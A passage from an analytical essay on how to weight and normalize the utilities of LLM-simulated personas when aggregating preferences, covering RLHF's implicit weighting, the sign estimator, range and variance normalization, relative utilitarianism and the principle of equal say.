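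A defender's best reply is that the persona's noise could simulate the person's noise. If the nurse would change her mind in 16% of repeated interviews, a good enough simulation of her would too, and its jnds would mean whatever hers do. But the model would have to predict both a person's usual answer and how often they waver. Most text probably gives it much better evidence about how people disagree with each other than about how one person would answer the same question twenty times.

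### The Sign Estimator

Some alignment researchers already take the raw average as their goal. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) define the target as the population-average utility, the mean of all users' utilities for each possible answer from a language model. They study how to estimate it when each user makes only a few comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues start from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method of training language models. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer fits one utility function to all their choices as if a single person had made them. Aouad and colleagues show that this can give the wrong result. Suppose 70% of users prefer x to y by 1, and 30% prefer y to x by 3. On average, y is better by 0.2, so it should win. With the logistic curve that RLHF uses, the first group chooses x 73% of the time and the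 second group 5%. Overall, x gets about 53% of the choices, so RLHF gives it the higher utility.

They also show that, under simplifying assumptions, RLHF weights each user by the average of p(1 − p) over the questions, where p is the user's probability of choosing the first answer. The weight is 0.25 for someone who is undecided between two answers and about 0.01 for someone who is 99% sure. Aouad and colleagues object that this discounts users whose choices vary little, whom they equate with those who care most strongly. This is the jnd view of noise, which they don't argue for. They add in brackets that such users may instead have the most informed opinion, which would be a different reason to listen to them.

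Their conclusion that RLHF ignores these users in the limit is too strong. A user's influence is the weight multiplied by the size of the user's utilities. For very large utilities, and with the normally distributed data they assume, the weight falls in inverse proportion to the size, so the user's influence levels off at a constant above zero. In the example above, the 30% who prefer y still lower the share for x from 73% to 53%. RLHF doesn't reflect how much these users care beyond a certain point, which makes it closer to giving every decisive user an equal say.

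Their alternative, the sign estimator, selects the utility function whose ranking agrees with the most individual choices. It assumes that users' utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, in which case most choices on each pair will favour the answer with the higher average utility. Some assumption of this kind is necessary because, as Aouad and colleagues note, recovering the average from such data is impossible in general. The sign estimator doesn't solve the two-group example, where the spread is lopsided and x still gets 53% of the choices.

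Aouad and colleagues used 200 digital twins, which are simulated personas each built from a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions, from a collection of more than 2,500. They prompted OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with a summary of each twin's survey and recorded the model's exact probability of preferring one answer to the other, for 43,834 pairs from a dataset used to train helpful assistants. They fitted a utility function to each persona's probabilities. Each function was a vector of 2,880 numbers, one for each feature of the text. They treated the average of the 200 vectors as the true population average.

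Next, they simulated individual choices from these personas and compared how well the two methods recovered the average vector. An angle of 0° between the estimated and true vectors is a perfect match, and 90° means they are unrelated. The disagreement rate is the share of pairs that the estimate ranks differently from the true average.

| Differences between personas | Angle, RLHF | Angle, sign estimator | Disagreement, RLHF | Disagreement, sign estimator |
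|---|---|---|---|---|
| As fitted | 63.2° | 41.6° | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Variance raised twelvefold | 74.4° | 49.7° | 18.2% | 11.2% |

The sign estimator reduced the angle by about a third, but the remaining error of more than 40° is still large. The estimator also reduced disagreement by 29%, though Aouad and colleagues report about 40% elsewhere in the paper. The fitted personas did not satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the method seems to tolerate some violation of it.

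The model assumes that every user's random noise comes from the same distribution, with its scale set to 1. Aouad and colleagues say that the exact probabilities let them recover each persona's utilities "up to the choice of origin", so only the zero point remains free. This is true only because they have already fixed the scale of everyone's noise. Their true average is therefore a raw average in noise units, and the experiment tests how well each method recovers it. The experiment can't test whether noise is the right unit, because different units would give a different true average from the same 200 sets of answers.

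The sign estimator may depend less on equal noise than the test does. Suppose users differ in noise, but at every noise level their utilities are spread symmetrically around the same average. When the average gap between two answers is zero, each user who prefers one answer has an equally noisy counterpart who prefers the other by the same amount, so the choices split evenly. The majority therefore still favours the answer with the higher average utility, even when the noise levels are unknown. This no longer holds if noisier users tend to have different opinions. For example, if supporters of one policy have shorter profiles and therefore noisier personas, that policy can lose the majority despite having the higher average utility.

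Aouad and colleagues justify averaging by citing Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. The theorem assumes that individuals and society all choose consistently between lotteries, that society treats everyone alike, and that society is indifferent whenever all individuals are. Under these assumptions, society must maximize the sum of individual utilities. But Harsanyi's utilities come from choices between lotteries, whereas Aouad and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that theirs describe definite outcomes. The theorem therefore doesn't directly support averaging utilities whose scale comes from choice noise.

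## Range normalization and relative utilitarianism

A developer can stop choice noise from setting the weights by giving every persona the same range. Range normalization divides a persona's utilities by the gap between its best and worst outcome. Subtracting the lowest utility first puts the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1:

rᵢ(o) = (μᵢ(o) − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

Here minᵢ and maxᵢ are the lowest and highest utilities in persona i's fit, so the scale factor is 1/(maxᵢ − minᵢ). If a persona becomes twice as noisy, its fitted utilities and their range both halve, so the normalized values stay the same.

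The earlier pair of personas disagree about x and y, and both like the compromise z. Their fitted utilities for x, y and z were 3, 0 and 2 for persona 1, and 0, 1 and 0.67 for the noisier persona 2. Range normalization changes persona 1's utilities to 1, 0 and 0.67 and leaves persona 2's unchanged. The compromise now averages 0.67, ahead of x and y at 0.5. That is the right result if persona 2 is only noisier. If persona 2 really cares a third as much about everything, x should have won, as it did before normalization.

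### The same scale for lottery utilities

Relative utilitarianism, a rule from welfare economics, also puts everyone on a scale from 0 to 1, but it uses a different kind of utility, inferred from choices between lotteries. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if a person's choices between lotteries meet a few consistency conditions, the person acts as if maximizing the expected value of a utility function. The choices determine this function except for its zero point and unit.

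A person's utility for z on the 0-to-1 scale is the probability p at which they are indifferent between z for certain and a lottery that gives their best alternative with probability p and their worst otherwise. Relative utilitarianism adds up these utilities across people, over a fixed set of alternatives.

Equal weights need a separate argument because, without an assumption of equal treatment, Harsanyi's theorem shows only that society maximizes some weighted sum of individual utilities. Börgers and Choo (2017) point out in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* that the weights could then depend on people's preferences. A planner could almost ignore someone for having bad taste, or give extra weight to someone with unusual preferences in order to protect minorities.

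### Axioms for equal weights

In *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999), Dhillon and Mertens derived equal weights by weakening Kenneth Arrow's axioms. Arrow proved that no rule for combining people's rankings meets all of a short list of reasonable conditions. One condition, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires society's ranking of x and y to depend only on how each person ranks x and y, which rules out any use of preference intensity. Dhillon and Mertens begin by quoting an argument that we can tell whose preference between x and y is stronger only by seeing how both people compare x and y with other alternatives.

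*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) uses an example from the economist David Pearce in which four of five children prefer x to y. Under x, each of the four gets 1,001 toys and the fifth child dies of an illness. Under y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth child is cured. The children's rankings of x and y don't show that the fifth child has far more at stake. Adding alternatives in which one of the other children dies reveals this, because one toy is then tiny compared with the gap between living and dying. If each child's scale runs from 0 to 1 and one toy is worth 0.001, x scores 4 in total and y scores about 5.

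Dhillon and Mertens therefore drop the requirement that society ignore intensity, but keep a weaker form of independence. If everyone regards an alternative as equivalent to some lottery over the others, even if the lottery differs from person to person, that alternative is redundant, and people's views about it should not affect how society ranks the rest. Another axiom, anonymity, requires that swapping two people's preferences leave society's ranking unchanged. They also assume a very weak monotonicity condition, one of a family of rules that stop extra support for an option from counting against it.

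The last condition is continuity, which broadly prevents a small change in people's preferences from abruptly changing society's. It has to be intricate because relative utilitarianism can itself change abruptly. In an example from Börgers and Choo, one person's utilities for three alternatives are 1, 0.5 + ε and 0, and another's are 0, 0.5 − 0.5ε and 1. The totals are 1, 1 + 0.5ε and 1. The second alternative wins for any positive ε, but all three tie at ε = 0.

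Dhillon and Mertens show that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies all of their axioms, and that none of the axioms follows from the others.

Börgers and Choo reach the same rule by a simpler proof. They imagine a planner who moves 1% of probability from Ann's best alternative to her worst, and ask how much probability must move from Bob's worst to his best to leave the planner indifferent. Under relative utilitarianism the answer is always 1%. They assume that society prefers whatever everyone prefers, then add three conditions on this rate of exchange:

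1. The rate between Ann and Bob depends only on their own preferences. Each person's weight can then depend only on that person's preferences, which rules out extra weight for being unusual.
2. The rate stays the same when people change their minds about redundant alternatives. With enough alternatives, a series of such changes can turn one set of preferences into another, so the weight can't depend on preferences at all. This rules out penalties for bad taste.
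3. Everyone receives the same treatment, so the constant weights are equal.

Dhillon and Mertens claimed that monotonicity implies the first of these conditions. Börgers and Choo disprove this with an example from Dhillon and Mertens's paper, in which a person's weight depends on how many others share the same preferences. They do not dispute the main theorem, which uses continuity to exclude such cases. They found more serious errors in a related 1998 paper by Dhillon alone, in both the statement of the main result and its proof, and did not know whether either could be repaired.

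Börgers and Choo's own theorem applies only when there are at least three people, no two of them have identical preferences, and there are more than six times as many alternatives as people. The simulated assembly's list of 373 outcomes would be long enough for up to 62 personas, but a panel of 100 would need more than 600. A later theorem by Peitler and Schlag needs only 204 for a panel of 100. Börgers and Choo also present their axioms as a description of how a planner might choose, and say that the axioms' moral plausibility is irrelevant to this purpose, so their work doesn't give a developer a moral reason to weight personas equally.

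*Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* (Karni and Weymark, 2024) describes a more openly moral argument that Edi Karni made in 1998. He assumed that people are equally well off if they have the same chances of getting their own best and worst alternatives. For example, Ann with a 70% chance of her best alternative and a 30% chance of her worst is as well off as Bob with the same chances of his. Society should then be indifferent about which of them receives a gain of a given size. This requires dividing each person's utility by its range.

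Segal's *Let's agree that all dictatorships are equally bad* (2000) studies how to divide resources. Its key axiom is that giving everything to one person is equally bad whoever that person is. This axiom leads to a weighted sum of utilities in which each person's weight is the inverse of the most utility they could get from society's resources.

Neither argument applies directly to a panel. In Karni's argument each person can receive a different lottery, and in Segal's each can receive a different share of the resources, but a panel's personas all share the same outcome. One persona's favourite outcome may also be good for most of the others, so choosing it is not like giving one person all the resources.

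Karni and Weymark return to shared alternatives. Suppose two people have opposite and equally strong preferences between two lotteries, and everyone else is indifferent. Their axiom says that society should be indifferent too. Added to Harsanyi's assumptions, this makes the weights equal, provided people's preferences differ enough. But "equally strong" means an equal gap on the 0-to-1 lottery scale, so the axiom already assumes that the scale is comparable between people. Karni and Weymark say plainly that this is a moral judgement.

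### Choice frequencies are not lottery choices

Like Harsanyi's theorem, all these results require utilities that predict choices between lotteries, which Thurstonian utilities may not do. The two kinds of utility can rank definite outcomes in the same order, but the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes may differ.

This can change which outcome has the highest average utility. Suppose persona 1's best outcome is x and its worst is y, persona 2's preferences are the reverse, and both put z in between. Choice frequencies give z a normalized utility of 0.4 for each persona, so z averages 0.4, while x and y each average 0.5. But both personas dislike risk, and each would take z for certain over a lottery between x and y unless the lottery gave more than a 60% chance of that persona's best outcome. On the lottery scale, z therefore averages 0.6 and ranks first. Averaging range-normalized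 Thurstonian utilities is not relative utilitarianism unless the two scales agree.

Mazeika and colleagues asked models to compare ordinary outcomes with lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. They fitted a utility to each lottery as if it were one more outcome, then compared this utility with the expected utility of the lottery's prizes. If the two were always equal, the fitted utilities would also predict choices between lotteries, and so would be von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities.

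The average error shrank as models became larger. Mazeika and colleagues found the same trend for implicit lotteries, which are events whose probabilities the model had to supply. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election should equal the average utility of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by their chances. The error on these lotteries had a correlation of −0.68 with the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

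The trend probably doesn't come from the unit of measurement. If choice noise is the unit, more capable models have larger utilities because they are more decisive, and this would make their errors larger too. If the researchers rescaled every fit to the same spread, the errors are comparable. But the error can still be too large for this purpose even if it falls. The test also covered models answering as themselves rather than as personas. A model that handles lotteries consistently might still play a cautious retiree who avoids every gamble, and the retiree's two scales would disagree.

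A test on personas would add lotteries to each persona's outcome list and fit utilities to the outcomes and lotteries together. The lotteries should state their probabilities, because otherwise a persona's answers reflect both what it values and what it expects to happen. They should also cover the whole list, including each persona's best and worst outcomes, since these set the scale. Under Mazeika and colleagues' default formula, adding 50 lotteries to a list of 373 outcomes requires about 20,000 more answers per persona, or 2 million for a panel of 100.

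The developer would then divide each persona's errors by its range, to make noisy and decisive personas comparable, and repeat some fits to see how much error comes from sampling alone. The direction of the errors also matters. If one persona's lotteries consistently score below their expected utility and another's don't, the first persona is more averse to risk, and its Thurstonian scale is distorted by a different amount.

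A developer could also measure utilities directly with lotteries. For each outcome, the persona chooses between that outcome and a lottery over its best and worst outcomes. Each step halves the range of probabilities that could contain the persona's switching point, so seven steps locate it to within 1%. With 20 answers at each step, the 371 outcomes between the best and worst would take about 52,000 answers per persona, less than half the number for a full Thurstonian fit. Near the switching point, noise in the persona's choices would sometimes make the search keep the wrong half.

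Catastrophes are harder to handle this way. If the worst outcome is an asteroid impact, a persona might refuse to swap a bicycle for a kayak if the swap carried even a one-in-a-million chance of the impact. The bicycle and the kayak would then have utilities within a millionth of each other. It is doubtful that a language model can play a person who distinguishes such small probabilities.

### Whether the top of every scale is equal

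Even if a persona passed the lottery test, we would still need a reason to give it the same range as everyone else. Philosophers call this scaling the zero-one rule. Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that if utility only represents the strength of someone's preferences, the zero-one rule is the only way to compare it between people. On this view, a utility number only shows where an outcome stands in one person's preferences. Everyone who gets their favourite outcome has their preferences satisfied as fully as possible, and everyone who gets their least favourite has them satisfied as little as possible. Setting the two ends of each scale equal then fixes every point between them.

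Amartya Sen had already rejected the rule in 1970. He doubted that it was especially fair, since other rules treat people just as symmetrically. For example, one could set everyone's worst option to 0 and make each person's utilities add up to 1. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, by Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, notes that this amounts to equalizing the gap between each person's mean and minimum utility when everyone rates the same number of options.

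Andrew Sepielli raised a similar objection to a proposal by Ted Lockhart, who wanted to weigh competing moral theories by giving each the same maximum and minimum in any decision. Sepielli asked why we should equalize those two points and not, say, the mean and the maximum.

These rules can give different results in a simple case. Suppose persona 1 gives x, y and z utilities of 1, 0.1 and 0, and persona 2 gives them 0, 1 and 0.9.

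| Rule | Scale factor, persona 1 | Scale factor, persona 2 | Average of y minus average of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal range (zero-one) | 1.00 | 1.00 | +0.05 |
| Equal sum above the worst (Sen) | 0.91 | 0.53 | −0.15 |
| Equal gap from mean to best (Sepielli) | 1.58 | 2.73 | +0.65 |

Sen's rule favours persona 1, who likes one outcome far more than the others, so x wins. Sepielli's rule favours persona 2, who dislikes one outcome far more than the others, so y wins easily.

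These alternatives don't refute Hausman by themselves. He could reply that they are possible formulas but poor measures of preference satisfaction, because they give two fully satisfied people different scores relative to their worst outcomes. For lottery utilities, the axioms provide another reply. The sum and the mean change when a person changes their mind about a redundant alternative, but the range does not. Anyone who thinks such changes should not affect a person's weight has a reason to prefer the range.

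That reason restricts which features of one person's preferences may affect the unit, but it doesn't show that the resulting units are worth the same across people. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) treats relative utilitarianism as one of several choices of common unit, each of which can give a different social ranking.

### Personas that care little about everything

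Suppose the outcomes are proposals for a state budget. One persona is a dialysis patient, and one proposal would close the only clinic she can reach. Another persona is content with nearly any budget but mildly prefers one that includes a new licence plate design. Range normalization sets the gap between each persona's best and worst outcomes to 1, so the second persona's mild preference about licence plates counts as much as the first persona's need for dialysis.

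With only two outcomes, range normalization removes all information about how strong each preference is. Every persona that isn't indifferent gives 1 to one outcome and 0 to the other, so an outcome's average is the share of personas that prefer it. In the earlier example of three personas, two preferred x by 1 and the third preferred y by 3. If x and y were the only outcomes, x would score 0.67 and y 0.33. The third persona's strong preference could not outweigh the two mild ones, which averaging was supposed to allow.

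Longer lists restore some information about intensity, because each gap counts as a share of the persona's own range. Range voting works similarly, with voters giving each candidate a score between 0 and 1. If the patient's list also includes her death and the other persona's list includes his, his preference about licence plates takes up only a tiny part of his range. The objection then applies only to someone who cares little about everything on the list, including death.

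*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* favors broad normalization, which sets each person's scale across all the decisions they might face, over narrow normalization, which sets it separately for each decision. Under broad normalization, someone with little at stake in a decision can have little influence on it. Narrow normalization can also produce cycles, recommending A over B, B over C, and C over A in three separate choices. Using one fixed list of outcomes for the whole panel avoids these cycles, but the ranking still depends on which outcomes are on the list.

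Karni and Weymark accept that their rule treats people as if everyone had the same capacity for well-being, even if this is false. They follow the economist Lionel Robbins, who wrote in 1938 that equal capacity was an ethical principle, not a scientific finding. If each person's well-being could be measured objectively, relative utilitarianism would probably not maximize the total. Karni and Weymark reply that the total might not be a good goal, because maximizing it favours people with a greater capacity for well-being, a result Edgeworth had accepted.

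This defence is stronger for a panel than for people whose stakes we can observe. We can't tell from pairwise answers whether a persona cares little or is noisy, so equalizing the ranges discards a difference that the developer couldn't interpret anyway. But a profile can contain better evidence than the answers. If it shows that a persona needs dialysis, we know something about her stake in the clinic, and range normalization ignores it.

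### Two estimates set the weight

Even if equal ranges are the right goal, range normalization has a practical weakness. A persona's range depends only on its highest and lowest fitted utilities, which are often the hardest to estimate. Without a penalty on large utilities, an outcome that loses every comparison makes the range infinite. Normalization then shrinks the gaps between all the other outcomes to zero, so the persona affects the average only by counting against its worst outcome.

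A penalty keeps the range finite but makes it depend on the settings. Suppose a persona's other outcomes lie between −2.5 and 2.5, and the fit puts the asteroid impact at −4, giving a range of 6.5. If more repeated answers move that value to −8, the range becomes 10.5, and the persona's weight on every other question falls by 38%. Answering more questions reduces the persona's weight here, whereas it tends to increase a persona's weight in a raw average.

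The range also grows with the number of outcomes, because a longer list is more likely to include an extreme one. The table gives the expected range, in standard deviations, for outcomes whose values are drawn independently from a normal distribution in one column and a uniform distribution in the other.

| Outcomes rated | Expected range, bell curve | Expected range, equally likely values |
|---|---|---|
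| 5 | 2.33 | 2.31 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| 373 | 5.9 | 3.4 |

This growth is harmless if it is the same for every persona. But a developer who saves money by asking some personas about 5 outcomes and others about 100 would give each persona in the second group less than half the weight of one in the first, even if all their values came from the same bell curve.

Range normalization can also give different weights to personas that rate the same outcomes. Suppose two personas' values have the same standard deviation, but one persona's values follow a bell curve and the other's are evenly spread. With 5 outcomes, they get nearly equal weight. With 100, the bell-curve persona gets about two thirds of the other's weight. Weights also differ by chance, because the range varies even among personas whose values come from one bell curve, typically by about 37% of its average with 5 outcomes and 12%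 with 100.

A developer could divide by the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of a persona's utilities, which is about 3.3 standard deviations for any reasonably long list of normally distributed utilities. One badly estimated catastrophe would then have little effect on the divisor. But the divisor can change when a persona changes its mind about a redundant outcome, so the axioms behind relative utilitarianism would no longer justify this method.

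## Variance normalization and the idea of equal say

Variance normalization bases each persona's scale on all of its utilities, so no single extreme outcome controls the weight. It divides the utilities by their standard deviation over the outcome list. Subtracting the mean first gives

zᵢ(o) = (μᵢ(o) − mᵢ) / sᵢ

where mᵢ is the average of persona i's utilities and sᵢ is their standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from mᵢ. Statisticians call the results z-scores. The scale factor is 1/sᵢ, so a persona's overall level of noise cancels, as it does under range normalization.

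The standard deviation is usually easier to estimate than the range. In the earlier example, moving the asteroid impact from −4 to −8 cut a persona's weight by 38% under range normalization. If the other 372 outcomes have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, variance normalization cuts the weight by only 6%. When personas' values are drawn from the same bell curve, with 100 outcomes each, their standard deviations vary by about 7% by chance and their ranges by about 12%. With 5 outcomes, the two measures are almost equally unreliable.

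Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord make the main philosophical case for the method in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They mostly discuss a person who is unsure which moral theory is true and wants to choose the option with the highest expected value across theories. To do this, the person needs to put the theories on a common scale, just as we do with personas. The person's confidence in a theory corresponds to the share of the panel that holds a view. They think their arguments also apply to comparisons between people.

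### Shapes of preference

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues first test the scales on theories whose ratings are distributed differently. A "Top-Heavy" theory rates most options about equally and a few as far worse, while a "Bottom-Heavy" theory rates a few as far better than the rest. They argue that a fair scale should give both theories the same influence because they are mirror images.

The scales suggested by Sen and Sepielli fail this test, since Sen's favours Bottom-Heavy preferences and Sepielli's favours Top-Heavy ones. Suppose one persona gives 1 to a single outcome and 0 to nine others, and a second gives 0 to a single outcome and 1 to nine others. Sen's scale gives the first persona nine times the weight of the second, and Sepielli's does the reverse. Range and variance normalization give the two equal weight.

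Their case against range normalization compares a "Bipolar" theory, which sorts options into two groups and sees little difference within each, with an "Outlier" theory, which has rare extremes in both directions and most options in between. In their example, Sophie has 1% confidence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose possible results range from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer is at the door, and she can save her family by lying. Range normalization makes the lie as bad on the first theory as the ten billion lives of agony are on the second, so she must tell the truth, and would have to even if her confidence in the first theory were 0.000001%.

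The example is a strong objection to range normalization, but variance normalization doesn't automatically do better. If the family has four members and the absolutist theory forbids half of all options, Sophie may lie only if the utilitarian values have a standard deviation below about 200 lives. If one option in a million lay at either extreme, the standard deviation would be ten million lives, and the 1% theory would still determine whether she may lie.

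### The principle of equal say

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues appeal to a "principle of equal say". If someone has equal confidence in several theories, each should have equal influence on the person's decisions. They argue that without such a principle, the choice of unit can favour one theory without anyone noticing. For example, total utilitarianism ranks populations by the sum of well-being and average utilitarianism by the mean. If the two theories agree on the value of changes in a world with one inhabitant, total utilitarianism will dominate almost every decision about a world with billions. If they instead agree on changes in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people, average utilitarianism will dominate.

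One objection to equal say is that nobody can be unfair to a theory, so if a theory implies that little is at stake, we should represent it that way. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare, so they distinguish three purposes a scale might serve. It could describe the true sizes of the stakes. It could replace them with fairer ones, for instance to restrain a "utility monster" whose preferences are so strong that they would settle every question. Or it could provide a workable convention when there are no true sizes to find.

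The fairness objection is weaker for people, since we can treat people unfairly. A persona is not a person, but it may represent a group of people who would have grounds to complain if the panel ignored them. A developer can then adopt equal say as a political ideal, like one vote per citizen, without claiming that all personas care equally.

### Equal distance from indifference

The principle needs a definition of influence. The first formal version starts from a persona that gives every outcome the same utility and therefore has no effect on which outcome has the highest average utility. Under this definition, a persona has more influence the further its utilities are from such indifference.

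With two outcomes, we can draw a persona's utilities as a point on a graph. Indifferent personas lie on the diagonal line where the two utilities are equal. A persona with utilities of −4 and 1 is 3.54 units from that line, and one with utilities of 3 and 4 is 0.71 units from it. To give them equal say, we make the second persona's utilities five times larger relative to the first's.

With n outcomes, the nearest indifferent point gives every outcome the persona's mean utility. The straight-line distance to it is the square root of the summed squared deviations, or √n times the standard deviation. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave out the √n and say the distance equals the standard deviation. The omission makes no difference if every persona rates the same number of outcomes. But if some rate 5 outcomes and others 100, setting the distances equal would make the second group's standard deviation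 about 4.5 times smaller than the first's, while variance normalization would make the standard deviations equal.

Other ways of measuring distance give other scales:

| Distance from indifference | Nearest indifferent value | Resulting scale |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute deviations | Median | Mean absolute deviation from the median |
| Straight-line (Euclidean) | Mean | Variance |
| Largest single deviation | Midpoint of best and worst | Range |

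So variance follows only if we assume Euclidean distance. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that this assumption isn't obviously right, but they point out in its favour that Euclidean distance treats all directions in the space equally, so rotating the space leaves every distance unchanged.

It is hard to see why this should matter for a panel. Each axis of the space represents an outcome, such as receiving a kayak. A rotation replaces the axes with mixtures of outcomes, and we have no moral reason to treat these mixtures like the outcomes themselves. We might want the scale to stay the same when two outcomes swap places on the list, but all three distances meet that condition. The first argument therefore supports choosing one of these scales over Sen's or Sepielli's, but it doesn't support choosing variance over the other two.

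### Equal voting power

The second version uses the idea of voting power, the chance that one vote decides an election when all the ways others might vote are equally likely. A persona added with a tiny weight to a large panel changes the panel's ranking of two outcomes only if the panel is almost tied between them and the persona prefers the one that is slightly behind. Doubling the persona's utility gap between the outcomes doubles the lead it can overturn, and so doubles its chance of being decisive.

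Equalizing the total chance of being decisive therefore means equalizing the average utility gap between pairs of outcomes, which is mean absolute difference normalization. But a persona may care more about some decisions than others. To account for this, we can multiply the chance of deciding each pair by what the persona gains from deciding it. Both are proportional to the gap, so the expected gain is proportional to the squared gap, whose average over all pairs is proportional to the variance.

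Suppose a single-issue persona gives 1 to one of ten outcomes and 0 to the rest, while a split persona gives 1 to five and 0 to five. Their standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.5. The first has a preference in only 9 of the 45 pairs of outcomes, and the second in 25. Variance normalization widens the gap between their preferred and other outcomes from 1 to 3.33 and 2, respectively, so the squared gaps over all pairs add up to 100 for each persona. The single-issue persona's larger gap makes up for the many pairs in which it has no preference.

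This time, the choice of variance depends on assuming that influence includes the size of the gain. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues find this more natural than counting only the chance of being decisive, and it is a plausible description of what voters want. But they measure each gain on the same normalized scale that the panel uses to decide. Doubling a persona's scale factor doubles both its chance of being decisive and the number assigned to each gain, so its expected gain appears to quadruple even though the persona cares no more about the outcomes than before.

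They describe the requirement as one of consistency, and it picks out a unique scale. But a developer who doubts that gains are comparable between personas has little reason to equalize them. The chance of being decisive is a probability, which means the same thing for everyone, so this developer should prefer the mean absolute difference. If gains are comparable, the developer could use their true sizes and would need another reason to normalize, such as restraining a utility monster.

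The proof also assumes that we know nothing about how the panel will rank the outcomes, so a near-tie is equally likely for every pair. A real panel will agree on how to rank some pairs. Suppose everyone puts an asteroid impact last. Two personas have opposite preferences between x and y, each by one unit, and both give 0 to seven other outcomes, but one puts the impact at −2 and the other at −6. Variance normalization gives the second persona only 38% of the first's weight on x and y. The second persona loses this influence because of its strong opinion about the impact, even though its vote on that outcome could never have been decisive.

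### Single-issue and split personas

The choice of scale matters most when personas have differently shaped preferences. The table shows the gap between each persona's best and worst outcomes after scaling, with the split persona's gap set to 1 in each column.

| Utilities for ten outcomes | Range | Variance | Mean absolute difference | Mean absolute deviation from median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five at 1, five at 0 (split) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
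| Evenly spaced from 0 to 1 | 1.00 | 1.57 | 1.36 | 1.80 |
| One at 1, nine at 0 (single-issue) | 1.00 | 1.67 | 2.78 | 5.00 |
| One at 1, one at 0, eight at 0.5 | 1.00 | 2.24 | 2.78 | 5.00 |

Suppose two single-issue personas want x, while three split personas have y among their five good outcomes and x among their five bad ones. With range normalization, y beats x 3 to 2. With variance normalization, x wins 3.33 to 3. The last scale is more extreme, since one single-issue persona can offset five split ones.

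Leicht (2023) proposes another rule meant to give theories equal say. It fixes the sum of the values each theory assigns, by analogy with cumulative voting, which gives every voter the same number of points to distribute. If the worst outcomes get no points, this rule also gives the single-issue persona five times the split persona's influence on its issue. Depending on how we define equal say, the single-issue persona's influence on that issue can therefore be anywhere from equal to the split persona's to five times as large.

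The difference between single-issue and split personas grows with the number of outcomes. Over 373 outcomes, a single-issue persona's standard deviation is only 0.052 of its range, so variance normalization lets it outweigh more than nine split personas on its issue. Someone who cares only about water rights might accept having no influence on the other 372 outcomes in exchange for more influence on that one. This exchange is reasonable if the AI will make decisions across the whole list, but if it only ever decides about water, the persona gains influence without giving any up.

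### Armstrong's doubts and later criticism

Stuart Armstrong, who worked on the problem with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, gives a less favourable account of variance normalization. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, he writes that their work failed in a certain sense, because they found no individual normalization that was clearly better than the others in every way. Individual normalizations set each utility function's scale independently of the other functions.

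He compares five scales on three properties:

| Scale | Same for a function and its mirror image | Unaffected by duplicate options | Unaffected by irrelevant distinctions between situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mean to best | No | No | Yes |
| Worst to mean | No | No | Yes |
| Variance | Yes | No | No |
| Mean absolute difference | Yes | No | No |

Range normalization, which Armstrong calls the dumbest of the five, has all three. None of the scales removes every incentive to misreport a utility function. Armstrong mentions a result by Cotton-Barratt that variance normalization resists such misreporting in some circumstances, but says he didn't fully understand it.

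The third property worries him most. Suppose an agent will face one of two equally likely situations and must plan what to do in each. One persona cares only about the choice between two actions in the first situation, and the other cares only about a similar choice in the second. Their expected utilities have equal standard deviations over the possible plans. Now suppose the second situation is split into two equally likely cases that differ only in the colour of some ink, so that a plan can specify a different action for each. The range of the second persona's expected utilities doesn't change, but their standard deviation falls by 29%, so variance normalization raises that persona's weight by 41%, although neither persona cares about the ink.

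This problem concerns plans, so a panel that compares fixed descriptions of the world avoids it. Duplicate options are a more direct threat. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives an example in which one theory assigns four options values of 18, 16, 6 and 0, and another assigns them 10, 4, 4 and 22. Both sets of values have a variance of 54. Splitting the last option into two with the same values raises the variances to 59.2 and 66.2, so the second theory loses about 5% of its weight relative to the first.

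Their solution is to give each option a size. If an option with a quarter of the total size is split into two with an eighth each, both variances stay at 54. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, agrees with Marcus Pivato that these sizes are an ad hoc addition with no independent justification. He adds that they don't help when a duplicate becomes available alongside the original option rather than being split from it. If a panel counts every option on its list equally, whoever wrote the list has already chosen the sizes.

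Armstrong also gives a reason to reconsider the gap from mean to best, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject because it treats a utility function and its negative differently. The mean is what a randomly chosen policy would achieve and the best is what an ideal one would, so the gap measures how much an agent could do for a utility function. He finds the worst outcome less relevant and thinks counting it may leave the agent open to extortion. This is a reasonable argument for asymmetry, although it gives little weight to a persona whose main concern is to avoid one disaster.

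Gustafsson mainly objects that variance normalization can lead to results that are worse by everyone's standards. His case concerns changing confidence in two theories, but a panel whose membership changes could have the same problem. In one decision, option x gives the first of two groups of personas 5 and the second 1, while option y gives both groups 4. In a later decision, the groups' positions are reversed. Each group has a 60% majority in the decision where x gives it 5. With only two options, variance normalization gives every persona the same gap between them, so the majority wins each time. Each group gets 5 once and 1 once, for a total of 6, when choosing y both times would have given it 8.

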